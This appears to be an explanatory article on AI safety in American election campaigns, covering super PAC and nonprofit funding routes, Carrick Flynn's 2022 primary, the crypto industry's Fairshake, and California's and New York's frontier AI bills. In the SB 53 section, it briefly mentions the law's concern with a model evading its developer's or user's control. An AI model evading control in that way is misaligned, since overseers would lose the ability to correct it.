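# AI safety in American election campaigns: candidates' records, donors, volunteers and voters

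## How American elections are financed and what AI safety means in them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. For years it was mainly a concern of researchers and a few donors, but between 2022 and 2026 it became an issue in American election campaigns. Some candidates ran on AI laws they had written, and people with a stake in those laws spent heavily to elect or defeat them. According to the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets, AI-focused super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had put $43.3 million into congressional races by mid-July 2026. The figure appears in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR, which discloses that it receives financial support from Anthropic, one of the AI companies involved. Most of the super PAC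 money came from two rival networks: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national standard, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

### Why the primary often decides

Elections to the House of Representatives usually have two rounds. Voters first choose each party's nominee in a primary, and the nominees then compete in the November general election. In most districts, one party is too strong to lose the general election. Lopez (2026) reported in *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* that the Cook Political Report, which rates races, considered 18 of the 435 House seats toss-ups in February 2026. Including seats that leaned toward one party, the total was 36, down from 48 at the same point in Donald Trump's first term. David Wasserman, Cook's senior elections analyst, attributed most of the drop to new district lines in Texas and California.

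Unite America, a group that campaigns to open up primaries, calculated that 7% of voters in effect chose 87% of the House in 2024 through primaries. In a brief for the same group, *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans*, Cerrone (2026) found that independents were 39% of the voting-age population but 11% of the primary voters who decided these seats. Primary voters also tend to be older, wealthier and more educated than the public, so a candidate who talks about AI in a primary is addressing an unrepresentative audience.

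Incumbents seldom lose primaries or general elections. *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections* (Torres-Spelliscy) gives their 2024 re-election rate as 96.6%. *Crowning Congress* (Sherman, 2026), also written for Unite America, counts 147 House candidates in 2026, most of them incumbents, who had no primary opponent and ran in districts the other party had no real chance of winning. But Dan Crenshaw of Texas lost his Republican primary in March 2026, and the next morning Valerie Foushee of North Carolina led her Democratic primary challenger by only 49.2% to 48.2%, according to Bloomberg Government's *First House Primaries Rattle Incumbents, Tee Up Runoff Elections* (2026). Still, a donor or volunteer who wants to affect who sits in Congress will usually do better with an open-seat primary, where no incumbent is running. In a safe district, the winner of that primary goes to Congress and,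 given the record of incumbents, probably stays for years.

New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), in Manhattan, leans so heavily Democratic that winning the 2026 Democratic primary made Micah Lasher all but certain to win in November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). He led Alex Bores by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted.

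Such margins amount to few votes. In a primary with 80,000 ballots, a four-point lead is 3,200 votes. A voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up changes the margin by two, so 1,600 switches would erase that lead, and 400 would erase a one-point lead. An ad campaign, a newspaper endorsement and a few hundred volunteers might each have moved 1,600 people, so it is easy to credit any of them with the result, but nobody can separate their effects using only the vote count.

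### Three channels for money

The simplest way to help a candidate is to give the campaign money, but federal law limits how much. Under the limits administered by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), one person could give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so a person could give $7,000 over the whole cycle, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Corporations may not give to federal candidates from their own treasuries. Political committees, including candidates' campaigns, must publicly identify anyone who gives more than $200 in a year, according to *Campaign Finance Law* (2019), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

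Donors may also give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Those limits applied to general-election campaigns, so the ruling had little effect on primaries. The caps on gifts to candidates remain in place, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). A gift to a party that the donor earmarks for one candidate still counts toward the donor's limit for that candidate.

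Super PACs, the second channel, grew out of two court rulings in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. In January, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* that corporations and unions could spend their own funds on independent election advertising. Two months later, an appeals court held in *SpeechNow* that the government could not cap contributions to committees that spend only on such advertising. A super PAC may take any amount from a person, company or union, but it may not give money to a candidate. It also may not take money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

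A super PAC spends its money on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines these as spending on communications that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, made without consulting or cooperating with any candidate or party. To decide whether an ad was independent, the FEC looks at who paid, what the ad contained, and what passed between the payer and the campaign. If a candidate asks for the ad, or has a material say in its audience or timing, its cost counts as a contribution and the ordinary caps apply. The same can happen if the payer and the campaign share a consultant who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and passes on its plans. However, most of these tests exempt information from public sources, including the candidate's website, so a super PAC's staff can read there which themes the candidate wants to stress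 without speaking to the campaign.

The third channel is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers groups that promote "social welfare". Such a group can engage in politics without publicly naming most of its donors. The main restraint is that campaign work may not be its primary activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) shows how loose this limit is. There is no fixed percentage, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) weighs the circumstances of each case, including staff and volunteer time as well as money. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but never finished them after receiving a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. The group can lobby without limit, provided the lobbying serves its purpose.

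Both sides of the AI dispute have used nonprofits of this kind. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, had more than $50 million on hand in April 2026, according to Brad Carson, one of its leaders. Its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million, so the public cannot identify the sources of some $30 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports those figures and also covers Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by the White House adviser David Sacks. That group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to back or oppose.

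### Following one gift of $1 million

Suppose a wealthy donor wants $1 million spent against a candidate in a House primary and would rather keep her name out of the newspapers. She can legally give the candidate's rival only $3,500 for the primary, and it would take 286 people giving that maximum to reach $1 million. A super PAC could accept the full amount but would have to name her. She therefore gives it to a 501(c)(4), which generally does not have to name its donors.

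The public cannot yet see the gift. The nonprofit's annual tax return will eventually include the amount, but not the donor's name. Under IRS rules in force since 2020, the nonprofit only has to keep the name on file and provide it if the IRS asks. Giving through straw donors is illegal, as Torres-Spelliscy notes, so the nonprofit has to be the real giver of whatever it passes on.

The nonprofit then gives $1 million to a super PAC, which must list the gift in its next periodic report to the FEC. Anyone can see the nonprofit's name in that report, but not who gave the nonprofit the money. The nonprofit must also report the payment on Schedule C of its tax return, which is public, but if its tax year is the calendar year, it files the 2026 return after the election. Chung explains that it may also owe a 21% tax on its political spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller, so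 a nonprofit with no investment income owes nothing.

The super PAC then spends the $1 million on television ads urging voters to reject the candidate, and it must disclose this spending quickly. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. During most of the last 20 days before the election, it must report within 24 hours once its spending reaches $1,000. A journalist can therefore learn the cost of the ads almost at once, but may have to wait until after the vote to find out even which nonprofit paid for them.

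Viewers at home learn the least about who funds a super PAC's ad. The ad must carry a notice of who paid for it and a statement that no candidate authorised it. On television, the written notice must stay up for at least four seconds and fill at least 4% of the picture's height. The notice gives the super PAC's name, which may not help viewers much, since the committees in the two AI networks have names like Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values.

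If the nonprofit had bought the ads itself, it would have had to report to the FEC and name some of its donors. A federal court widened that requirement in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. This gives donors who value privacy a reason to prefer the indirect route.

Super PACs also give money to each other. In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and Public First's main super PAC sent $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy. Adding up the receipts of every committee in a network counts those dollars twice, so figures for independent expenditures are more reliable than figures for money raised.

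It is harder to say whether anyone broke the rules in 2026, because the FEC needs four members to approve enforcement actions and had fewer for 19 months, including most of the campaign. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters on December 7, 2026, the day the Senate was due to vote on two nominees who would restore the quorum. Throughout those 19 months, the agency's staff kept publishing finance reports, so the spending figures exist, but the commission could not act on a complaint about, for example, coordination.

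### The AI issues that campaigns mix together

Candidates and their opponents use "AI" as a heading for several disputes that have rather little to do with one another.

- Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from AI, including loss of human control over it. It is the original concern of many people in AI safety. Laws that address it deal with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Bores co-sponsored, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.
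- On jobs, many voters fear that AI will replace workers. Leading the Future also campaigns on jobs, from the other direction: its leaders say a national framework would create them.
- Parents worry about children and chatbots, meaning what a chatbot may tell a child or encourage a child to do.
- Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, use a great deal of electricity, and people who live near them worry about their power bills and the environment. In May 2026 demonstrators gathered at the Utah state Capitol to oppose one.
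- The last dispute is over who should regulate: Congress, the states, or both.

A voter can care about any one of these without caring about the rest. Someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may have no opinion on whether humans could lose control of an AI system, and blocking the data centre would not make a model safer. Advocacy groups know which concerns are more familiar. In April 2026, several of them wrote to a group of Democrats, urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support. The sentence Axios quoted from the letter listed rising costs, harms to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies, but not catastrophic risk.

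If a candidate wins after promising to hold down power bills, the win is weak evidence that voters want rules for frontier AI developers, even if the candidate also supports such rules and donors backed the campaign for that reason. Ads also don't have to mention the issue their donors care about, so a super PAC with an interest in AI law can attack a candidate over an unrelated issue.

### Preemption

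Preemption is the overriding of state laws by a federal law or policy. It comes in stronger and weaker forms. Congress could set a minimum standard for AI and let states go further, set one national standard and forbid states to add to it, or suspend state AI laws without replacing them.

Leading the Future argues for a national approach. In an early ad against Bores, it warned that laws like New York's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". It reasons that a company offering the same model everywhere would have to satisfy many legislatures at once, and that bad policy could let China take the lead in AI. When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it described the group as opposing federal efforts to freeze the states' progress "without adequate federal safeguards".

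Both positions leave room for a national standard, but they differ on what should happen until there is one. Federal legislation had stalled as of July 2026, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry policy group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that there seemed to be "little energy" going into writing the standards. If Congress overrode the states under those conditions, it would remove laws like New York's and put little or nothing in their place. If it did nothing, a few state legislatures could end up making policy for companies that operate nationwide. Most other AI issues in these campaigns divide the two networks less sharply, because neither opposes, for instance, protecting children in principle.

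Each side also has money at stake. Leading the Future's main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, told NPR that the political antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

A federal AI law would in practice need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. One new House member can do little to win those votes, and White doubted that Bores would have had much influence on AI law in his first years. She thought the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates who might take a position on regulation. If she is right, judging the effect of the money requires looking at how other politicians behaved afterwards, as well as at who won.

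## Two precedents: Carrick Flynn in 2022 and the crypto industry in 2024

Before the AI super PACs existed, donors tried two different ways of using campaign money for a specialised cause. In 2022, a committee funded mostly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $11 million trying to put one sympathetic newcomer, Carrick Flynn, into Congress. He lost by a wide margin. In 2024, the crypto industry spread a much larger sum over many races, hoping to influence politicians who never appeared in its ads, and claimed great success.

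### An AI researcher who ran on pandemics

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, Oregon, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's house. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship, then went to Yale Law School and did legal and human rights work abroad. After that he spent years on AI policy. His staff profile at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Carrick Flynn*, lists him as a research fellow there and, before that, as founding assistant director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. At Georgetown he wrote *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a brief advising the government.

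Few people with Flynn's background had ever run for Congress, but AI played little part in his campaign. His three key messages in the candidate survey that accompanies Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)* were green jobs, recovering from COVID and preventing future pandemics, and "Results. Not Politics."

Flynn stressed pandemics partly for personal reasons. *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022) reported that he had worked on the subject since 2015 and had helped write a policy that went into a White House plan. Congress then stripped it out of the 2021 infrastructure bill. Flynn called this "insanity" and said he wanted to go back and get that part right. His supporters also made a strategic argument in *Friends or relatives in Oregon*, an appeal for volunteers. They wrote that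 nobody in Congress had really opposed the $65 billion plan but that it was nobody's core issue, so even a junior member who cared enough might get it funded. Every voter had also just lived through a pandemic, while ChatGPT's release was still six months away.

### The money behind Flynn

Oregon had gained a House seat after the 2020 census, so the race had no incumbent, and nine Democrats entered the primary. The Cook Political Report rated the general election a toss-up.

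Bankman-Fried, the 30-year-old head of the crypto exchange FTX, was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. Many of its members worry about pandemics and advanced AI. He had said on a podcast that "the amounts spent in primaries are small" and that a donor with an opinion could therefore have an impact. His committee, Protect Our Future, started in January 2022 with the stated aim of electing "champions for pandemic prevention". According to *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), a profile by FactCheck.org, he gave $23 million of the $28 million the committee had raised by the end of June.

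The committee was buying television time for Flynn by late February. It spent $10,452,690 supporting him and $935,705 opposing Andrea Salinas, the state representative who became his main rival, according to federal filings collected in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* (2022).

Two other committees brought the total to more than $13 million. House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, does not usually take sides in primaries but spent about $1 million on Flynn. Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC whose stated purpose was to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, although he is white. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) showed that Bankman-Fried's money had gone to both. He had given House Majority PAC $6 million,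 and Protect Our Future was the only donor to Justice Unites Us.

Justice Unites Us had begun spending in April, so it did not have to name its donor until May 20, three days after the primary. Its report wrongly named a health care group that knew nothing about the gift. Justice Unites Us corrected the report after the newspaper asked about it, and called the mistake a typo.

### Small donors and volunteers

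Effective altruists also gave directly to the campaign, when the limit was $2,900 per election. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Flynn's former boss at Oxford, awarded pandemic preparedness grants at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He wrote a forum post titled "The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)". VanderHart quotes his conclusion that people should donate if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million in donations.

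That figure came from simple arithmetic. Snyder-Beattie guessed that if donors quickly met the campaign's $1 million target, Flynn would save more than 250 hours of fundraising calls and his chance of winning would rise by at least two percentage points. Dividing $1 million by 0.02 gives $50 million, the implied cost of a guaranteed win. He also supposed that Flynn might have a 1-in-500 chance of eventually getting something like the $65 billion plan through Congress, which works out to an expected $130 million in preparedness spending. The case depends heavily on the two-point effect, which nobody had measured. If the true effect was a fifth of a point, the implied cost of a win would be $500 million.

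The campaign had reported raising $830,000 by late April, most of it from outside Oregon. According to the appeal *Friends or relatives in Oregon*, about 50 effective altruists were knocking on doors in the district in the last days before the vote. Others phoned voters from elsewhere. The appeal gave Flynn a 47% chance of winning and described the race as "especially close".

### The backlash and the result

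The ads presented Flynn as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs. In one, the mayor of Tualatin, who had never met Flynn in person, praised him while he smiled and said nothing. By early May the advertising had lifted Flynn to a lead in the polls, according to Willamette Week's *How Oregon’s New Congressional District Could Become a Colony* (2022), whose headline suggests the newspaper's critical attitude.

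Flynn's opponents mostly kept their complaints quiet until April 11, when they learned about House Majority PAC's ads. Six of them condemned the spending in a joint statement, and Oregon's Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". Representative Ruben Gallego, who chaired the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's BOLD PAC, objected that the party's money was helping a rival of Salinas, whom BOLD PAC supported with about $1 million. Many people suspected that House Majority PAC had backed Flynn in return for Bankman-Fried's gift. The gift doesn't prove a bargain, but House Majority PAC never explained why it thought Flynn was the strongest candidate for November.

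Flynn said he had never talked to Bankman-Fried. In a podcast clip that Grisales used in a radio report, he said he found it "hilarious" that someone had drawn him as the Manchurian Candidate with Bankman-Fried's head. In the final week, Protect Our Future began attacking Salinas, the only Democrat it opposed that year. Willamette Week took the attack as a sign that the race was still close (*Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days of Oregon Congressional*, 2022).

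Flynn lost to Salinas, with 18.4% of the vote to her 36.8%, or 13,052 votes to 26,101. The state's official count, the *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022), shows her ahead of him in all five counties. Outside groups had spent about $1,000 for each vote he received. About 6,500 of her voters would have had to switch to him to change the result, or 130 for each of the 50 canvassers.

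The volunteers' estimate of a 47% chance may still have been reasonable when they made it. A poll during the campaign had Salinas ahead of Flynn by only 18% to 14%, and more than two-thirds of voters chose neither. In a race like that, either candidate might win, possibly by a wide margin. But a volunteer's few dozen votes are likely to matter only if the final margin is small, and a near-even chance of winning is poor evidence that it will be. The same poll also gave some reason to doubt Flynn's chances, since 26% of voters had an unfavourable opinion of him, against 7% for Salinas.

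### What one lost race can support

Effective altruists discussed the defeat at length on their online forum. They concluded most firmly that a candidate needs a local record, especially if he is backed by millions of dollars of outside money, because voters will wonder what the donor wants. Flynn had moved back to Oregon only in 2020 and had voted in just two elections since he turned 18. A local Democratic official who joined the discussion counted fewer than ten donations to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. She thought his supporters would have done more for pandemic prevention by taking the cause to Salinas.

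Other participants were more hopeful. They thought second place out of nine was a good result for a first attempt, and that someone who prepared for years could win. They also noticed that opponents had attacked the crypto connection much more than effective altruism or Flynn's work on AI. Several worried about their own judgement, because after well-known members announced large donations, few people asked how likely the money was to change the result.

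Flynn's defeat alone shows that $13 million and a committed group of volunteers do not guarantee a nomination, even with help from the party's own super PAC. His campaign also shows that an effective altruist can run without opponents making the movement a major issue, although they may simply have had stronger lines of attack.

The cause of the defeat is much harder to establish, because Flynn had no local record, a poor voting history, a crypto billionaire backing him and a strong opponent. Nobody knows how he would have done without the ads. If he would have got 3%, the money gained him 15 points, even if the last few million dollars did nothing or put people off. A participant in the forum thread *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* noted that political scientists generally doubt that money has much effect on results, but less so for little-known candidates. Flynn's early rise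 in the polls fits that pattern.

Protect Our Future also supported Lucy McBath in Georgia, Robert Garcia in California and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, who all had more political experience than Flynn and won their primaries. Their wins fit the lesson about local records. But McBath was already in Congress, the committee presumably preferred candidates with good prospects, and it spent far less on each of the three than on Flynn. Experience, prospects and the committee's spending all varied together, so three wins and a loss cannot show which of them mattered. The advice to build a local record is probably right, but the main reason to believe it is that it agrees with what people already knew about primaries. The advice to vote in every election takes so little effort to follow that it hardly needs evidence.

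Bankman-Fried had talked of spending $1 billion on the 2024 elections, but FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Torres-Spelliscy, the Justice Department maintained that FTX and its sister firm had made $100 million in illegal contributions through straw donors in the 2022 elections. Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who had given Protect Our Future $1 million, pleaded guilty to acting as a straw donor. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year sentence for fraud, but prosecutors never tried him on the campaign finance charges. He said he had also supported Republicans through undisclosed channels, so Protect Our Future's filings showed only part of his political spending.

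### Fairshake's method

The crypto industry came back in 2024 with Fairshake, a super PAC that spent close to $200 million that election cycle. According to Astral Codex Ten's late 2025 blog post *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, most of the money came from four donors that gave roughly $40 million to $50 million each: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple.

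Protect Our Future had put almost half its money into one race. Fairshake supported candidates in both parties, many of them safe incumbents, and spent its largest sums attacking a few critics of the crypto industry. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Influence Game* (2024) opens with one of them, Katie Porter, a House Democrat known for her hostile questioning of executives, who was running for the Senate in California. Three weeks before the primary, she learned that Fairshake, a group she had to look up, planned to spend about $10 million against her. She had raised $30 million for her entire campaign.

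Most voters had no strong views on crypto, so Fairshake's ads did not mention it and instead praised or attacked candidates over issues voters cared about, such as health care and inflation. Flynn's ads had likewise focused more on jobs than on pandemics.

### The deterrence argument

The blogger danieleth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the crypto industry aimed to give politicians a reason to side with it, whatever voters wanted, and never to persuade voters about crypto. Leading the Future later borrowed the approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026).

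A legislator who is thinking of supporting strict crypto rules can expect few of her voters to reward her for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that Fairshake will attack her, and that an attack would cut her chances by 20 percentage points, supporting the rules lowers her chance of re-election by two points on average. That may be more than she gains, so she keeps quiet, and Fairshake spends nothing on her race. One expensive attack can influence hundreds of legislators in this way. Fairshake's spending in support of safe incumbents also rewards those who cooperate.

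This works only if legislators believe that the attacks change results. The 2024 cases are weaker evidence of that than Fairshake suggested. Porter finished a distant third in a primary that sent two candidates to the general election, so the ads would have had to make her lose a great many votes to change the outcome. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and another critic of the industry, lost his seat that November, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". But Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, and Brown lost by fewer than four. A Democrat could easily have lost there without any crypto money in the race, though Brown's margin was small enough that a very large ad campaign could have mattered.

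Even if both of them were losing anyway, the deterrent could still have worked. Nervous legislators react to the story that Fairshake ended Brown's career, and they are unlikely to check it against the polls. Torres-Spelliscy lists the industry's gains under Trump, including the favourable GENIUS Act and a Securities and Exchange Commission that largely stopped regulating crypto. These gains don't settle whether the deterrent worked, because Trump had his own reasons to help the industry. He had promised to make America the world's crypto capital, and his family had a crypto business. Better evidence would be changed votes from legislators who had favoured strict rules before 2024, particularly those with close races ahead.

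### A 92% win rate

After the November 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. It had claimed 91% in 2024. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the 2026 races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 she classed as competitive. Her total of 84 wins in 92 races is almost the same as the spokesman's.

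The safe seats account for nearly all of the high win rate. If a committee with no influence backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin to choose its side in the other 18 races, it would expect to win nine of those, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90%. White also calculates that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to backing candidates who lost.

The 10 wins in 18 competitive races are not a good measure of influence either. A committee that backed only candidates it expected to lose without its help might win half its races and have changed the result in each one it won. Crypto super PACs as a whole did somewhat better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million backed winners. Their failures there included $10.3 million spent trying to stop Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary.

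Brown ran again in 2026, in a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat, and won even though the crypto industry, by White's count, spent $64 million against him. His victory weakens the industry's ability to deter lawmakers from opposing it. White argues that much of the industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and Brown, whose 2024 defeat Fairshake had claimed credit for, will now vote on crypto bills again. His victory doesn't prove that the ads had no effect in 2024, because he faced a different opponent in a different political year, and he might have won by more in 2026 without the industry's spending.

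## The state AI bills that gave candidates a record, 2024 to 2026

Until 2024, anyone who wanted to reward or punish politicians over AI safety had much less of a record to judge them by than the crypto industry had on crypto. That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53. That December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating a rewrite that brought it close to California's law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, and Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's. Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026, as did Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act.

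All three bills identify the most powerful models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and each sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 1047 also set rules for large computing clusters, defined as those able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that minimum would need nearly 12 days to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice.

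### SB 1047: a ban on releasing dangerous models

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached Newsom, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, using computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue threshold, so a start-up without customers could have had the same duties as Google.

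Before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with limited redactions. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

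From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

The main penalties were capped at a percentage of the market cost of the compute used to train the model. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for a later violation. If the compute cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. The state could also sue for damages.

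Wiener had already made concessions by then. An April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) let a developer make a "positive safety determination", a finding that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The final bill relied on testing and reasonable care instead, and it replaced a proposed Frontier Model Division with a nine-member board. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

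Supporters of the bill argued that developers needed to have duties before release because some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are too large for lawsuits to compensate victims afterwards. The tech industry called the bill an innovation killer and lobbied intensely against it, as Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, named OpenAI among the opponents and described the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers.

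That liability was probably the hardest part of the bill to defend. A developer cannot test every use of a general-purpose model, and "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, so a company could make an honest judgement and still lose in court. The bill partly addressed this by requiring courts to consider how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer at least as careful as its competitors would have had a decent but not guaranteed defence.

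Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Taken literally, his first objection supports regulating more models, which the companies that lobbied for the veto did not want. Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

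### SB 53: companies write the rules and have to follow them

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to design a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the working group's report. The groups behind the bill were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

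AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither definition still includes a test based on the cost of training.

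Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish and justify the change. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally.

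Smaller frontier developers have fewer obligations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk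 of death or serious injury. Civil penalties can reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

In SB 53, Wiener gave up SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, its shutdown requirement, its checks on computing customers and its penalties based on training cost. An earlier version of SB 53 would still have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law does not require audits.

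The remaining provisions hold companies to their own promises. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. A developer that already had a good framework would therefore have little new work, but it could no longer quietly ignore that framework when a competitor was about to overtake it. The law's weakness is that a company can write an undemanding framework and comply with it, because the state can punish violations but cannot require a stronger framework.

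### The RAISE Act before and after Hochul

The RAISE Act was much closer to SB 1047 when Bores and Gounardes introduced it in March 2025 than when it passed in June. The original text, New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, included annual outside audits, whistleblower protections and penalties of up to 5% of training compute costs, or 15% for later violations. The version the legislature passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped the audits and whistleblower protections and replaced the percentages with fixed limits. It still banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

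New York's governor has unusual power over a bill that the legislature has passed. By custom, lawmakers do not send her a bill until she asks for it, so she can leave a controversial one until the end of the year. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* cites a ban on non-compete agreements that lawmakers passed in June 2023. Governor Hochul did not request it until December 22, and then vetoed it. She can also agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to pass changes, known as chapter amendments, in the next session.

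Hochul opened the negotiations over RAISE by proposing to replace it with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer and the legislators could not accept it, but the two sides eventually agreed on SB 53's text with some stronger provisions. She signed the bill on December 19, 2025. In her memorandum, she objected that the June version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

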